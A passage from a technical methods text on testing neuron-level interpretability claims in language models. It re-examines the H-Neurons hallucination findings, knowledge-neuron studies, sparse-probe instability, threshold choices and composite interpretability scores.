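The ordinary ablation gives −0.04, which makes the component look unimportant. The other runs show that it contributes 0.50 directly, but when it is removed, the divisor offsets 0.29 of the drop and later components offset 0.17. The analyst should report −0.04 as the effect of removing the component and −0.50 as its direct effect. For a neuron in an early layer, freezing everything later also blocks its normal route to the output, so a neuron with a small direct effect may still be important. Frozen outputs no longer match their inputs, so these runs also need the distance check for unusual states.

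Graded doses then show what kind of response it is. For matched prompts, the analyst sets the neuron to doses of +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1 and measures each later component's contribution. Contributions of −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0 indicate a counterweight that was active all along. Contributions of 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 indicate a backup that switches on only after the signal is gone. Both rise by 0.8 between the first dose and the last, so the analyst couldn't distinguish them from the change between those two doses alone.

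For a conventional ablation on matched prompts, the analyst should calculate the dose for every prompt and report how many doses fall outside the range from −1 to +1. Without matched prompts, the analyst can move the activation towards its mean in steps, for example a quarter of the distance at a time. This shows whether the output changes steadily or only after most of the neuron's variation has been removed, although it doesn't isolate one property as the dose formula does.

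## Testing whether the selected neurons are the only ones that would do

A claim that a behaviour is localised in particular neurons implies that a different set of neurons would not have had the same effect. Correctly measuring the effect of the selected neurons does not establish this. Many such claims start with a sparse probe, a classifier that gives almost every neuron a weight of zero, and the analyst reports the few neurons with nonzero weights as the ones that carry the behaviour. But when several neurons carry the same information, which of them get nonzero weights is largely arbitrary.

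### Why a sparse probe picks arbitrarily

A sparse probe minimises its prediction error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$, where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights instead, $\lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$.

Suppose neurons A and B always have identical activations, and the probe predicts best when their weights add up to 2. Every split of that total gives the same predictions, so the splits differ only in their penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are as follows.

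| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all four, so the neuron the analyst reports may depend on a detail of the software, such as which weight it updates first. The L2 penalty is lowest for the even split.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are nearly so, the L1 probe tends to keep the one that fits the sample slightly better, and a new sample can reverse the choice. If a model had ten such pairs and the probe kept one neuron from each, two probes trained on fresh samples would agree on only about five of their ten neurons, yet predict equally well. Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net in 2005 partly for this reason. It combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so it tends to keep correlated neurons together.

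### Two pitfalls in ranking neurons

The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov identified is judging a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. To separate the ranking from the probe, they gave their linear probe and their probe that assumes normality the same seven rankings of M-BERT's coordinates. Three rankings came from the two probes and the difference in means, three were those rankings reversed, and one was random.

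In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the three proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones. In the other combinations, one probe beat the other even when it used a random or reversed ranking. The probe that assumes normality often won by memorising words, as its low selectivity on control tasks showed. With few neurons, the linear probe did better using the other probe's ranking than using its own. An analyst should therefore score a ranking with at least two probes and include random and reversed rankings for comparison.

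They tested for the other pitfall, mistaking encoded information for used information, by changing the top-ranked coordinates. Setting coordinates to zero did little, and in layer 2 the model could usually lose about 400 of its 768 without making more errors. They then shifted each coordinate towards its typical value for a different label:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

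Here $q_j(z)$ is the mean of coordinate $j$ for words with label $z$, such as present tense, and $q_j(z')$ is its mean for words with another label, such as past. The multiplier $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and falls to 0 down the ranking. The shift succeeded if the model predicted the same word with only the attribute changed, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps".

The table gives the success rate in layer 2 when it levelled off, and the number of coordinates shifted at that point.

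| Attribute | Linear probe's ranking | Normal probe's ranking | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39%, 60 coordinates | 26%, 150 | 38%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 28%, 110 | 19%, 100 | 35%, 60 |
| Spanish gender | 29%, 50 | 25%, 80 | 37%, 50 |

The ranking that gave the best probing accuracy for small sets, from the probe that assumes normality, was the least effective here.

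The success of the difference in means is less clear-cut. Each coordinate moves in proportion to its difference in means, so ranking by that difference produces the largest total shift by construction. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift. Multipliers of up to 8 may also take the model into states it doesn't reach on ordinary text.

### The H-Neurons claim

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse probe to look for neurons associated with hallucinations (plausible but false answers) in six models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, ten times per question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly without refusing.

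Their input to the probe was each neuron's contribution to the output of its MLP, a measure called CETT:

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert a_j \mathbf{w}_j \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}_j$ the neuron's output weights and $\mathbf{h}$ the whole output of the MLP at that token. They averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer and, separately, over the other tokens. The probe had to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. Neurons with positive weights became the H-Neurons.

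The strength of the penalty was chosen to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Good performance on TriviaQA after suppression is therefore not independent evidence about these neurons, because that performance was used to select them.

H-Neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons, with about 35 in Gemma-3-4B. Probes that used H-Neurons identified false answers on TriviaQA with 70% to 84% accuracy, 14 to 20 percentage points better than probes that used the same number of random neurons. They were better by 8 to 15 points on web questions (NQ-Open) and by 7 to 17 points on biomedical questions (BioASQ). The H-Neuron probe did worse than the random-neuron probe only for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, with 43% accuracy compared with 51%.

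Beating random neurons shows that H-Neurons are unusually predictive, not that no other selected set would do as well.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured compliance by how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading context, abandoned correct answers when challenged, and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. They describe no such intervention on random neurons, so the experiment is evidence that H-Neurons affect the output, but not that they affect it more than other neurons do. They also measured compliance rather than the factual errors used to find the neurons.

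### The audit and its five diagnostics

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, each with 348,160 MLP neurons. They took 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, ran a separate search on each dataset, and kept every neuron with a nonzero weight. Each search found between two and nine neurons.

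In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that their detection results exceed the original results of Gao and colleagues on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare how far their AUROC exceeds 0.5 with how far the original accuracy exceeds that of random neurons. They also say the original figures come from a different model family, although the figures match those for Gemma-3-4B. The next table compares similar quantities for that model, using probes trained on TriviaQA. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on true and false answers, which equals ordinary accuracy on Gao and colleagues' balanced test sets.

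| Test questions | Gao and colleagues, accuracy | Cavus and colleagues, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

This is a successful replication of about the same strength, with nine neurons instead of about 35. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas the original excluded questions that a model refused to answer. Their probe may therefore partly detect refusals.

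Three of the five diagnostics test a single search. The Jaccard similarity in the table is the intersection over union of two sets of neurons.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with an unselected neuron | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean Jaccard similarity of selections from five bootstrap samples | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
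| Share of selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

All nine results are warning signs. Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a highly correlated partner. The TriviaQA results come from a separate run that selected ten neurons, not from the run that selected the nine neurons Cavus and colleagues later suppressed.

The fourth diagnostic compares suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random neurons from the same layers. The fifth measures how much the neurons found by different searches overlap, and a Jaccard similarity near zero is the warning sign. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ searches shared four neurons (a similarity of 0.29), TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one (0.08), and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The searches in Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ shared three (0.23).

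Cavus and colleagues concluded that the selected neurons predict hallucinations and have a larger causal effect than random neurons, but are not the only location for the behaviour. They call their thresholds empirical guidelines rather than principled limits, and the diagnostics themselves also need checking.

### Was the effect specific to these neurons?

The table shows the share of questions that the models answered correctly.

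| Model and dataset | No intervention | Selected neurons set to zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose outcome changed. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

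$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The p-values were below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ. But the test compared suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, so it can't show that these neurons matter more than randomly chosen ones.

On TriviaQA, the random neurons account for 1.4 points of the 2.4-point fall. The remaining 1.0 point, or 5 questions out of 500, is the effect specific to the selected neurons. If exactly five outcomes differed, all in the same direction, an exact McNemar test would give $p = 2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.06$. Any further differences would have to split evenly between the two directions, which would raise $p$.

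Cavus and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which could give up to 2,500 answers. But the seeds probably reused most of the same questions, because the reported accuracy on TriviaQA varies by only 0.003 to 0.004, while accuracy on independent samples of 500 questions would typically vary by about 0.022. If so, pooling the answers would count many questions more than once.

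The analyst should compare the selected set with many random sets on the same questions. With n random sets, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1/(n + 1), so five sets can't give a value below 1/6, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. One average is not enough, as the BioASQ result shows. The random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while the selected neurons lowered it by half as much.

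Another problem is that accuracy fell in both experiments, although suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise it. The scoring may explain the drop, since a model that refuses instead of guessing gets no credit. The selected sets may also have included neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether suppression damaged the models' general abilities, and they list this test as the most important follow-up.

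### Checking the other diagnostics

Each selected neuron's highest correlation is the best of about 348,000, so some of it could be luck. For unrelated, normally distributed neurons, the highest of that many correlations would be about 0.11 with 2,000 responses and 0.45 with 100, so luck alone is unlikely to explain values above 0.7. But most neurons in the model may have a match this strong, and Cavus and colleagues give no figure for randomly drawn neurons. If 85% of random neurons also had one, the result would not be specific to H-Neurons.

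A correlated partner isn't necessarily a substitute either. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two neurons and $s$ the selected neuron's correlation with hallucination. The partner's own correlation with hallucination can be anywhere in the range

$$rs \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

With $r$ = 0.7 and $s$ = 0.5, this runs from −0.27 to 0.97. The partner is certain to predict in the same direction only if $r$ exceeds 0.87. A direct check is to replace the selected neuron with its partner, retrain the probe and see whether the AUROC falls.

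Five bootstrap samples are too few to judge individual neurons. If all five selections include a neuron, its true selection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If all 100 of 100 selections include it, the lower limit is 97%. Five samples also can't distinguish BioASQ's 0.69 from the threshold of 0.7.

That threshold is strict for small sets. Two sets of ten neurons that share eight have a similarity of 8/12 = 0.67 and fail, as do two sets of four that share three (3/5 = 0.6). The similarity also falls when the sets differ in size. Reporting how often each neuron recurs over 100 or more samples would be more informative.

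Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, retrained H-Neuron probes with five random seeds in each of 60 experiments and found a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.467 between the selected sets of neurons. They took this as confirmation of a genuine signal, while Cavus and colleagues took a similar figure, 0.47, as a warning. Both readings are reasonable. Two random sets of ten neurons would almost never share even one, so the signal is real, but about a third of the selected neurons change from one run to the next.

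The comparison with the L2 penalty largely repeats the correlation check. Suppose 50 interchangeable neurons share a total weight of 2, and an unrelated neuron has a weight of 0.1. The L2 probe gives each of the 50 a weight of 0.04, so all of them rank below the unrelated neuron. An L1 probe might keep one of the 50 with a weight near 2. The two probes would then select different neurons because of the correlation alone, so a low overlap between their selections isn't separate evidence.

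Cavus and colleagues calculated the probability that two datasets would share at least four selected neurons if every neuron were equally likely to be chosen. For TriviaQA and BioASQ, it was $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$. Antverg and Belinkov made the same assumption when they compared the 70 coordinates shared by the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and French with the 13 expected by chance. But a probe may favour neurons with large or variable contributions, whatever the labels. If both searches effectively chose from the same 500 neurons, the probability for TriviaQA and BioASQ would be about 5 in a million, and if they chose from the same 50, it would be 4%.

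The analyst can avoid the assumption by shuffling the labels within each dataset, repeating both searches and counting the shared neurons. The overlap between Gemma and MedGemma is weaker evidence of a general mechanism because MedGemma started as a copy of Gemma.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested more directly whether other neurons would work as well. They probed four models on medical questions, using neurons from each model's best layer. The selected neurons beat random neurons from the same layer mainly in sets smaller than about 50. By about 300 neurons, selected and random sets did equally well.

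However, these results need to be compared with a null model. The published counts indicate that the probes used four datasets together, and the rate of false answers varied widely between them. For BioMistral, it was 61% on one and 4.5% on another. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising the dataset. The last column below shows the AUROC of a null model that uses only each dataset's rate of false answers, calculated from those counts.

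| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probes predict hallucination barely better than the dataset's identity alone does, and random neurons could easily encode that identity. The evidence that information about hallucination is widespread and redundant is much stronger for Llama. Repeating the comparison within each dataset would establish whether random neurons carry information about hallucination or only about the dataset.

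Vankadaru and colleagues made the comparison missing from the audit by changing both selected and random neurons. Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). They also applied McNemar's test to targeted and control interventions on the same questions, in 16 combinations of model and dataset. None of the differences was significant after a Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. The interval still allows the selected neurons to have twice the effect of random ones, so this doesn't prove that the neurons are equivalent. The researchers also note that several of the tests had fewer than 50 false answers.

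Vaddi and Vaddi found even smaller effects. They scaled H-Neurons in three models on 200 questions from each of six domains. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32), and scaling random neurons barely changed it. Other components may have compensated for the loss, so the result doesn't prove that the neurons do nothing in the intact model.

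Vaddi and Vaddi also tested five models for transfer between domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 in a new one. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, between 0.63 and 0.87, but all their datasets contained short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi included tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a "hallucination" is a wrong classification. Their result is evidence against a universal hallucination detector but is less informative about a set of neurons for factual questions.

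The best evidence for a specific effect concerns invented citations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) searched 1.77 million neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for those associated with errors in authors, titles and other fields. They used the elastic net with stability selection, which repeats the fit on many subsamples and keeps the neurons that recur. This deals with much of the instability of a single L1 probe. Suppressing the selected neurons made the citations more accurate, amplifying them caused more errors, and ablating random neurons brought no improvement. However, the intervention covered only one model, and outperforming random neurons is an easier test than outperforming a second carefully selected set.

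### Which parts of the H-Neurons claim survive

The claim that small sets of neurons predict false answers still holds. Two other groups reproduced it with their own data and labels, although the accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question.

The evidence for a causal effect specific to H-Neurons is weaker than either the original paper or the audit suggests. The original paper did not compare its interventions with interventions on random neurons. The audit found a specific effect of one percentage point on TriviaQA but did not report a suitable test of it. The citation study makes such effects more plausible in general, but it concerns different neurons and a narrower behaviour.

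The claim of unique localisation is unsupported. The correlations and unstable selections are what we would expect if many sets of neurons could do the job, but none of the five diagnostics tests for another such set. An analyst can test for one by removing the selected neurons from the data and rerunning the whole search, then removing their close correlates as well and searching a third time. Suppose the AUROC is 0.81 at first, 0.80 without the selected neurons and 0.66 with their correlates removed too. A group of similar neurons would then carry the information, and the selected ones would be interchangeable with others in the group. If the AUROC were still 0.80 in the third search, neurons outside the group could also do the job.

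The same approach works for the causal claim. The analyst suppresses the original set and the rival set separately, on the same questions, and compares their effects with each other and with those of random sets matched for layer, activity and output weights. If the original and rival sets had similar effects, that would rule out unique localisation, even if both effects were far larger than those of the random sets.

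## Changing the threshold or the claim after a check fails

A failed check doesn't always mean that the analyst has to discard the finding. If a rival set of neurons works as well as the original set, for example, the original neurons may still affect the output. The analyst has to work out which part of the claim depended on the failed assumption, and change that part:

1. Decide what the failure affects. It can be the error rate (how often irrelevant neurons or inputs pass), the size of the effect, or the meaning of the claim.
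2. If it affects the error rate or the size, look for a method that doesn't need the assumption, such as a permutation test instead of a t-test.
3. If no such method is practical, keep the statistic and recalibrate the threshold on data that lack the effect.
4. If the failure affects the meaning, narrow the claim. A stricter threshold won't help. With only Quora questions to go on, a higher cut-off for BERT's neuron 221 would still have selected questions about songs.
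5. Withdraw the claim if the corrected result is no better than the null model's.
6. Repeat every check that depends on what has changed. A new threshold selects different neurons, so ablation results for the old set no longer apply.

The table applies this to examples from earlier sections. Only the figure of 120 neurons is new and invented.

| Failure | Affects | Response | Claim before | Claim after |
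|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have heavy tails | Error rate | Recalibrated threshold | 400 neurons respond to French, about 5% of them false findings | 120 neurons respond to French, with at most a 5% chance of any false finding |
| Tokens from one document are correlated | Error rate | Withdrawal | The neuron responds to French (score 4) | None, because the corrected score is 0.56 |
| A random network does as well | Meaning | Narrower claim | This layer of BERT computes sentiment | A probe can predict sentiment from word information in this layer |
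| The description fails on other text | Meaning | Narrower claim | Neuron 221 responds to questions about songs | Among Quora questions, those about songs activate neuron 221 most |
| The match score ignores missing labels | Meaning | Different method | The neuron detects black cats | The neuron detects cats |
| The patch creates unusual states | Size | Narrower claim | Patching the neuron lowers the margin by 1.5 | Patching lowers the margin by 0.3 on the 40% of prompts where the state stays ordinary |
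| Other components compensate | Size | Different method | The component contributes 0.04 to the logit | Removing the component lowers the logit by 0.04, but its direct effect is 0.50 |
| Another set works as well | Meaning | Narrower claim | The behaviour resides in these neurons | These neurons are one of several sets that affect the behaviour |

When several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole group instead of picking one.

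### New thresholds need new data

Suppose a threshold fails a check, and the analyst tries five new ones and reports whichever gives a significant result. If the neuron is irrelevant and each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one significant result can be as high as 25%. For independent tests, it is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6%. Tests of one neuron at neighbouring thresholds usually give similar results, which makes the chance lower but still above 5%. It is about 9% if the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.9.

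Picking the threshold with the highest score also exaggerates the effect. If the true score is 0.50 at all five thresholds, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the five estimates will average 0.56.

The usual solution is to divide the data into three parts, keeping each document entirely within one part. In the exploring part, the analyst can read inputs, look for candidate neurons and try different methods. The analyst uses the calibrating part to choose the threshold and measure how often it passes irrelevant neurons or inputs. The analyst then writes down the neurons, the threshold, the statistic and the result that would count as a failure, and runs the analysis once on the confirming part. Psychologists adopted preregistration, a public version of this practice, after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

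If the finding fails in the confirming part and the analyst changes the threshold again, that part has become calibrating data, and the next test needs new text. Unlabelled text is easy to obtain, but labelled text may not be. Splitting the data into three equal parts also makes the standard error in the confirming part √3 (about 1.7) times what it would be with all the data.

An analyst who has too little data to split can include the threshold search in a permutation test. This works like the test on the highest-scoring neuron, except that for each shuffle the analyst records the best score across the five thresholds. The false-positive rate stays at 5%, but the reported effect will still be too large.

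### Plotting the result against the threshold

A threshold sensitivity plot shows the result over a range of thresholds, together with the null model's result at each one. The next table gives invented values for two such plots. In both, the analyst suppressed the highest-ranked neurons and measured the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The last row gives the largest fall among 19 random sets of the same size.

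| Neurons suppressed | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Finding B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest fall for a random set | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Reporting only the results for 200 neurons would make the two findings look equally good. Finding A beats the random sets at every size, so the claim doesn't depend on the choice of 200. Finding B appears at one size and disappears when the set grows, which suggests noise. However, the five results for finding A aren't independent, because each set contains the smaller ones and the questions may be the same.

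The plot should mark the threshold the analyst chose and show how many neurons pass at each value. If the size of the effect changes steadily with the threshold, as it does for finding A, the analyst should describe the trend and not just quote one figure.

### What a passed check leaves possible

Passing a check doesn't prove the assumption, because a small sample can detect only large violations. Suppose an analyst sets a cut-off at three standard deviations above the mean and tests it on 2,000 independent ordinary inputs. A normal distribution predicts 2.7 values above the cut-off, and the analyst finds 3. The 95% interval for the true rate still runs from 0.03% to 0.44%, which is 3.2 times the normal rate. The same data would also be compatible with the t distribution from the earlier examples, which has 2.7 times the normal rate.

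The analyst should therefore report the largest violation consistent with the data and recalculate the conclusion with it. If the neuron exceeds the cut-off on 5,000 of a million new inputs and the concept is rare, a normal distribution predicts that about 1,350 of those 5,000 are false alarms, but the interval allows up to about 4,400. Most of the detections would then be false instead of correct, so the check has not settled whether the detections can be relied on. It would have been enough if the analyst only needed to know that fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs exceed the cut-off.

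### The knowledge-neuron dispute

One of the best-known claims about individual neurons has gone through several such revisions. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for MLP neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT sentences with the answer left blank, about nine phrasings per fact, and calculated an attribution score for each neuron:

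$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored each neuron by how much the probability of the right answer changed as the neuron's value went from zero to its actual activation. It kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score on a prompt and recurred in at least 70% of the phrasings. It then raised or lowered the 70% threshold until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. The resulting average of 4.13 is a product of this adjustment, so it isn't evidence that facts occupy about four neurons.

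Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons selected for high activation lowered it by only 1.5%. However, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the fall in probability when the neuron alone is set to zero. The method therefore selected neurons by nearly the same effect that the experiment measured, and Dai and colleagues do not describe using separate prompts for the test. Selecting neurons on half of the phrasings and suppressing them on the other half would show how much of the 29% is due to selection.

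Two other results are less circular. On text from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the sentence contained both parts of the fact, and close to 0 on other sentences. Changing the neurons' output weights to replace a fact made BERT give the new answer 34.4% of the time, while the same change to random neurons never did. But changing output weights has no effect if a neuron is inactive, so random neurons that were equally active would have been a fairer comparison.

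Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the knowledge neuron thesis in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied the same search to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", and found one neuron for plural "these" and "those" and another for singular "this" and "that". They also measured localisation without either of the adjustable thresholds, by calculating how similar the pattern of attribution scores was across prompts. Grammar was about as localised as facts on every measure.

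Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", and also of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often precedes plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together. They tested 24 words at the 5% level, so one significant result could easily be due to chance, but other words with a similar bias showed weaker changes in the same direction.

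They also found that suppression reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the grammatical and the ungrammatical word. This is compatible with the original 29%, because if the right answer's probability falls by 29% from 0.80, it is still 0.57 and the choice doesn't change. For facts, they cite tests of the editing method on two larger models, in which between 1.7% and 47.9% of edits produced the intended answer.

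Their remaining evidence concerns ROME, a later method that edits MLP weights. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues argue that the edits therefore do not change knowledge. A defender of localisation could reply that the model may store each direction and each wording of a fact separately. The examples are stronger evidence against calling the edited content "knowledge" than against the claim that particular weights store a particular association.

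### Later replies

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether a fact has the same neurons in every phrasing. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one phrasing, divided by the number found for at least one. They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a threshold. They tried both a fixed threshold and one set by Otsu's method, which picks the value that best separates the scores into two groups. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent facts when they used Dai and colleagues' method to locate neurons.

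| Model | Fixed threshold | Otsu's method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44 | 59 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60 | 79 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84 | 77 |

With either rule, most facts in the two LLaMA models are inconsistent. But the choice of rule determines whether LLaMA3 is worse than LLaMA2 and whether most facts in GPT-2 are inconsistent.

The score is also strict. Suppose four neurons are found for each of nine phrasings, two that appear for every phrasing and two that appear only for that phrasing. The score is 2/(2 + 18) = 0.10, even though half of the neurons found for each phrasing are stable.

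Chen and colleagues cite t-statistics above 100 as evidence for the division into two groups, but the test compares the groups on the same score that was used to define them. If an analyst drew 27,738 scores (the number of facts in the full dataset) from one normal distribution and split them into a lower and an upper half, the t-statistic would be about 220. Chen and colleagues report values of 219 to 236 for GPT-2.

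Their editing experiment is better evidence. In LLaMA3, they erased the neurons found for one phrasing and scored how well the erasure carried over to the others. The score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings of an inconsistent fact raised the score to 0.40, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. They concluded that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons are associated with the question rather than the fact.

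*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports that in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, eight neurons were among the 20 with the highest attribution for at least 16 of 20 prompts about different facts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh interprets them as neurons that adjust a prediction that attention layers have already assembled. Some of them are active on over 75% of all tokens, so zeroing them may put the model in an unusual state. Balogh acknowledges that GPT-2 may differ from BERT, where facts about different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

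Other researchers have changed which units the claim is about or what those units are said to encode. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that models store more facts than they have neurons, and that features extracted from many neurons describe facts better. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) recounts the discovery of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate subsets that can each express the same fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) defends the localisation of people and things rather than facts. It reports that suppressing a neuron selected for one entity in Qwen2.5-7B makes the model lose facts about that entity, and that activating the neuron is often enough to restore them.

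The original claim, in its strong form, was that BERT stores each fact in a handful of neurons. The evidence supports this version:

Suppressing about four selected MLP neurons lowers BERT's probability for the right answer on fill-in-the-blank prompts by about 29%. This figure may be inflated because the selection used the same effect. The neurons are more active on text that expresses the fact in the prompt. The same method also finds neurons for grammatical number. In the larger models tested, most facts do not have the same neurons in every phrasing. None of these results shows that a fact is stored only in the selected neurons.

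### What an average of scores can hide

Analysts who run several checks may want to combine them into one score. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, proposes InterpScore, the average of four measures between 0 and 1:

- selectivity, which measures how well the neuron's activation separates images of the concept from other images
- causal impact, the relative change in the model's output when the neuron is zeroed or doubled, rescaled to stay below 1
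- robustness, which measures how little the activation changes when the image is distorted but people can still recognise it
- human consistency, the share of the neuron's most activating images in which people recognise the concept

Averaging a neuron's scores can hide a failed check. Suppose neuron A scores 0.60 on all four measures, while neuron B scores 1.00 for selectivity, 0 for causal impact, 0.60 for robustness and 0.80 for human consistency. Both average 0.60, but B has no effect on the output, which someone choosing a neuron to intervene on needs to know.

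Something similar happens in the thesis, which scored ten neurons (here channels) in a CLIP image model.

| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |

The Trump neuron has about twice the causal impact of the sailboat neuron, but people recognise the sailboat images more often, and the averages are identical.

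Equal weights don't give the measures equal influence either. Bocini chose highly selective neurons, so selectivity was at least 0.999 for all ten. It therefore adds 0.25 to every score and doesn't help distinguish between the neurons. Human consistency varies most, and its correlation with InterpScore in the published table is 0.86, compared with 0.01 for causal impact. Ranking these neurons by InterpScore is therefore close to ranking them by how easily people recognise the images.

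Bocini also reports that the average of the other three measures predicts human consistency better than selectivity alone, with a rank correlation of 0.33. With ten neurons, that correlation isn't significant (p = 0.35), and the scores in the published table give only 0.09. The text reports a rank correlation of −0.76 between causal impact and robustness, but the table's scores give 0.02.

The thesis recommends reporting the four measures alongside the average. An analyst who needs a yes-or-no decision should set a minimum for each measure and reject a neuron that falls below any of them. The average may still be useful for deciding which neurons to examine first.

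### How many checks does exploratory work need?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes an exemption for exploratory work, and there is a good argument for it. Strict corrections discard real leads along with false ones, and a false lead does little harm if someone tests it before relying on it.

Testing false leads takes time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 neurons are relevant to a concept. A screen that passes 5% of irrelevant neurons and 80% of relevant ones yields 495 false leads and 80 real ones. A stricter screen that passes 0.1% and 50% yields about 10 false leads and 50 real ones. If each lead takes an hour to test, the first screen's leads take 575 hours and the second's about 60. The looser screen makes sense only if the extra 30 neurons are worth the other 515 hours. Quick checks, such as shuffling the labels or comparing the neuron with random ones, are therefore worthwhile even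 at the screening stage.

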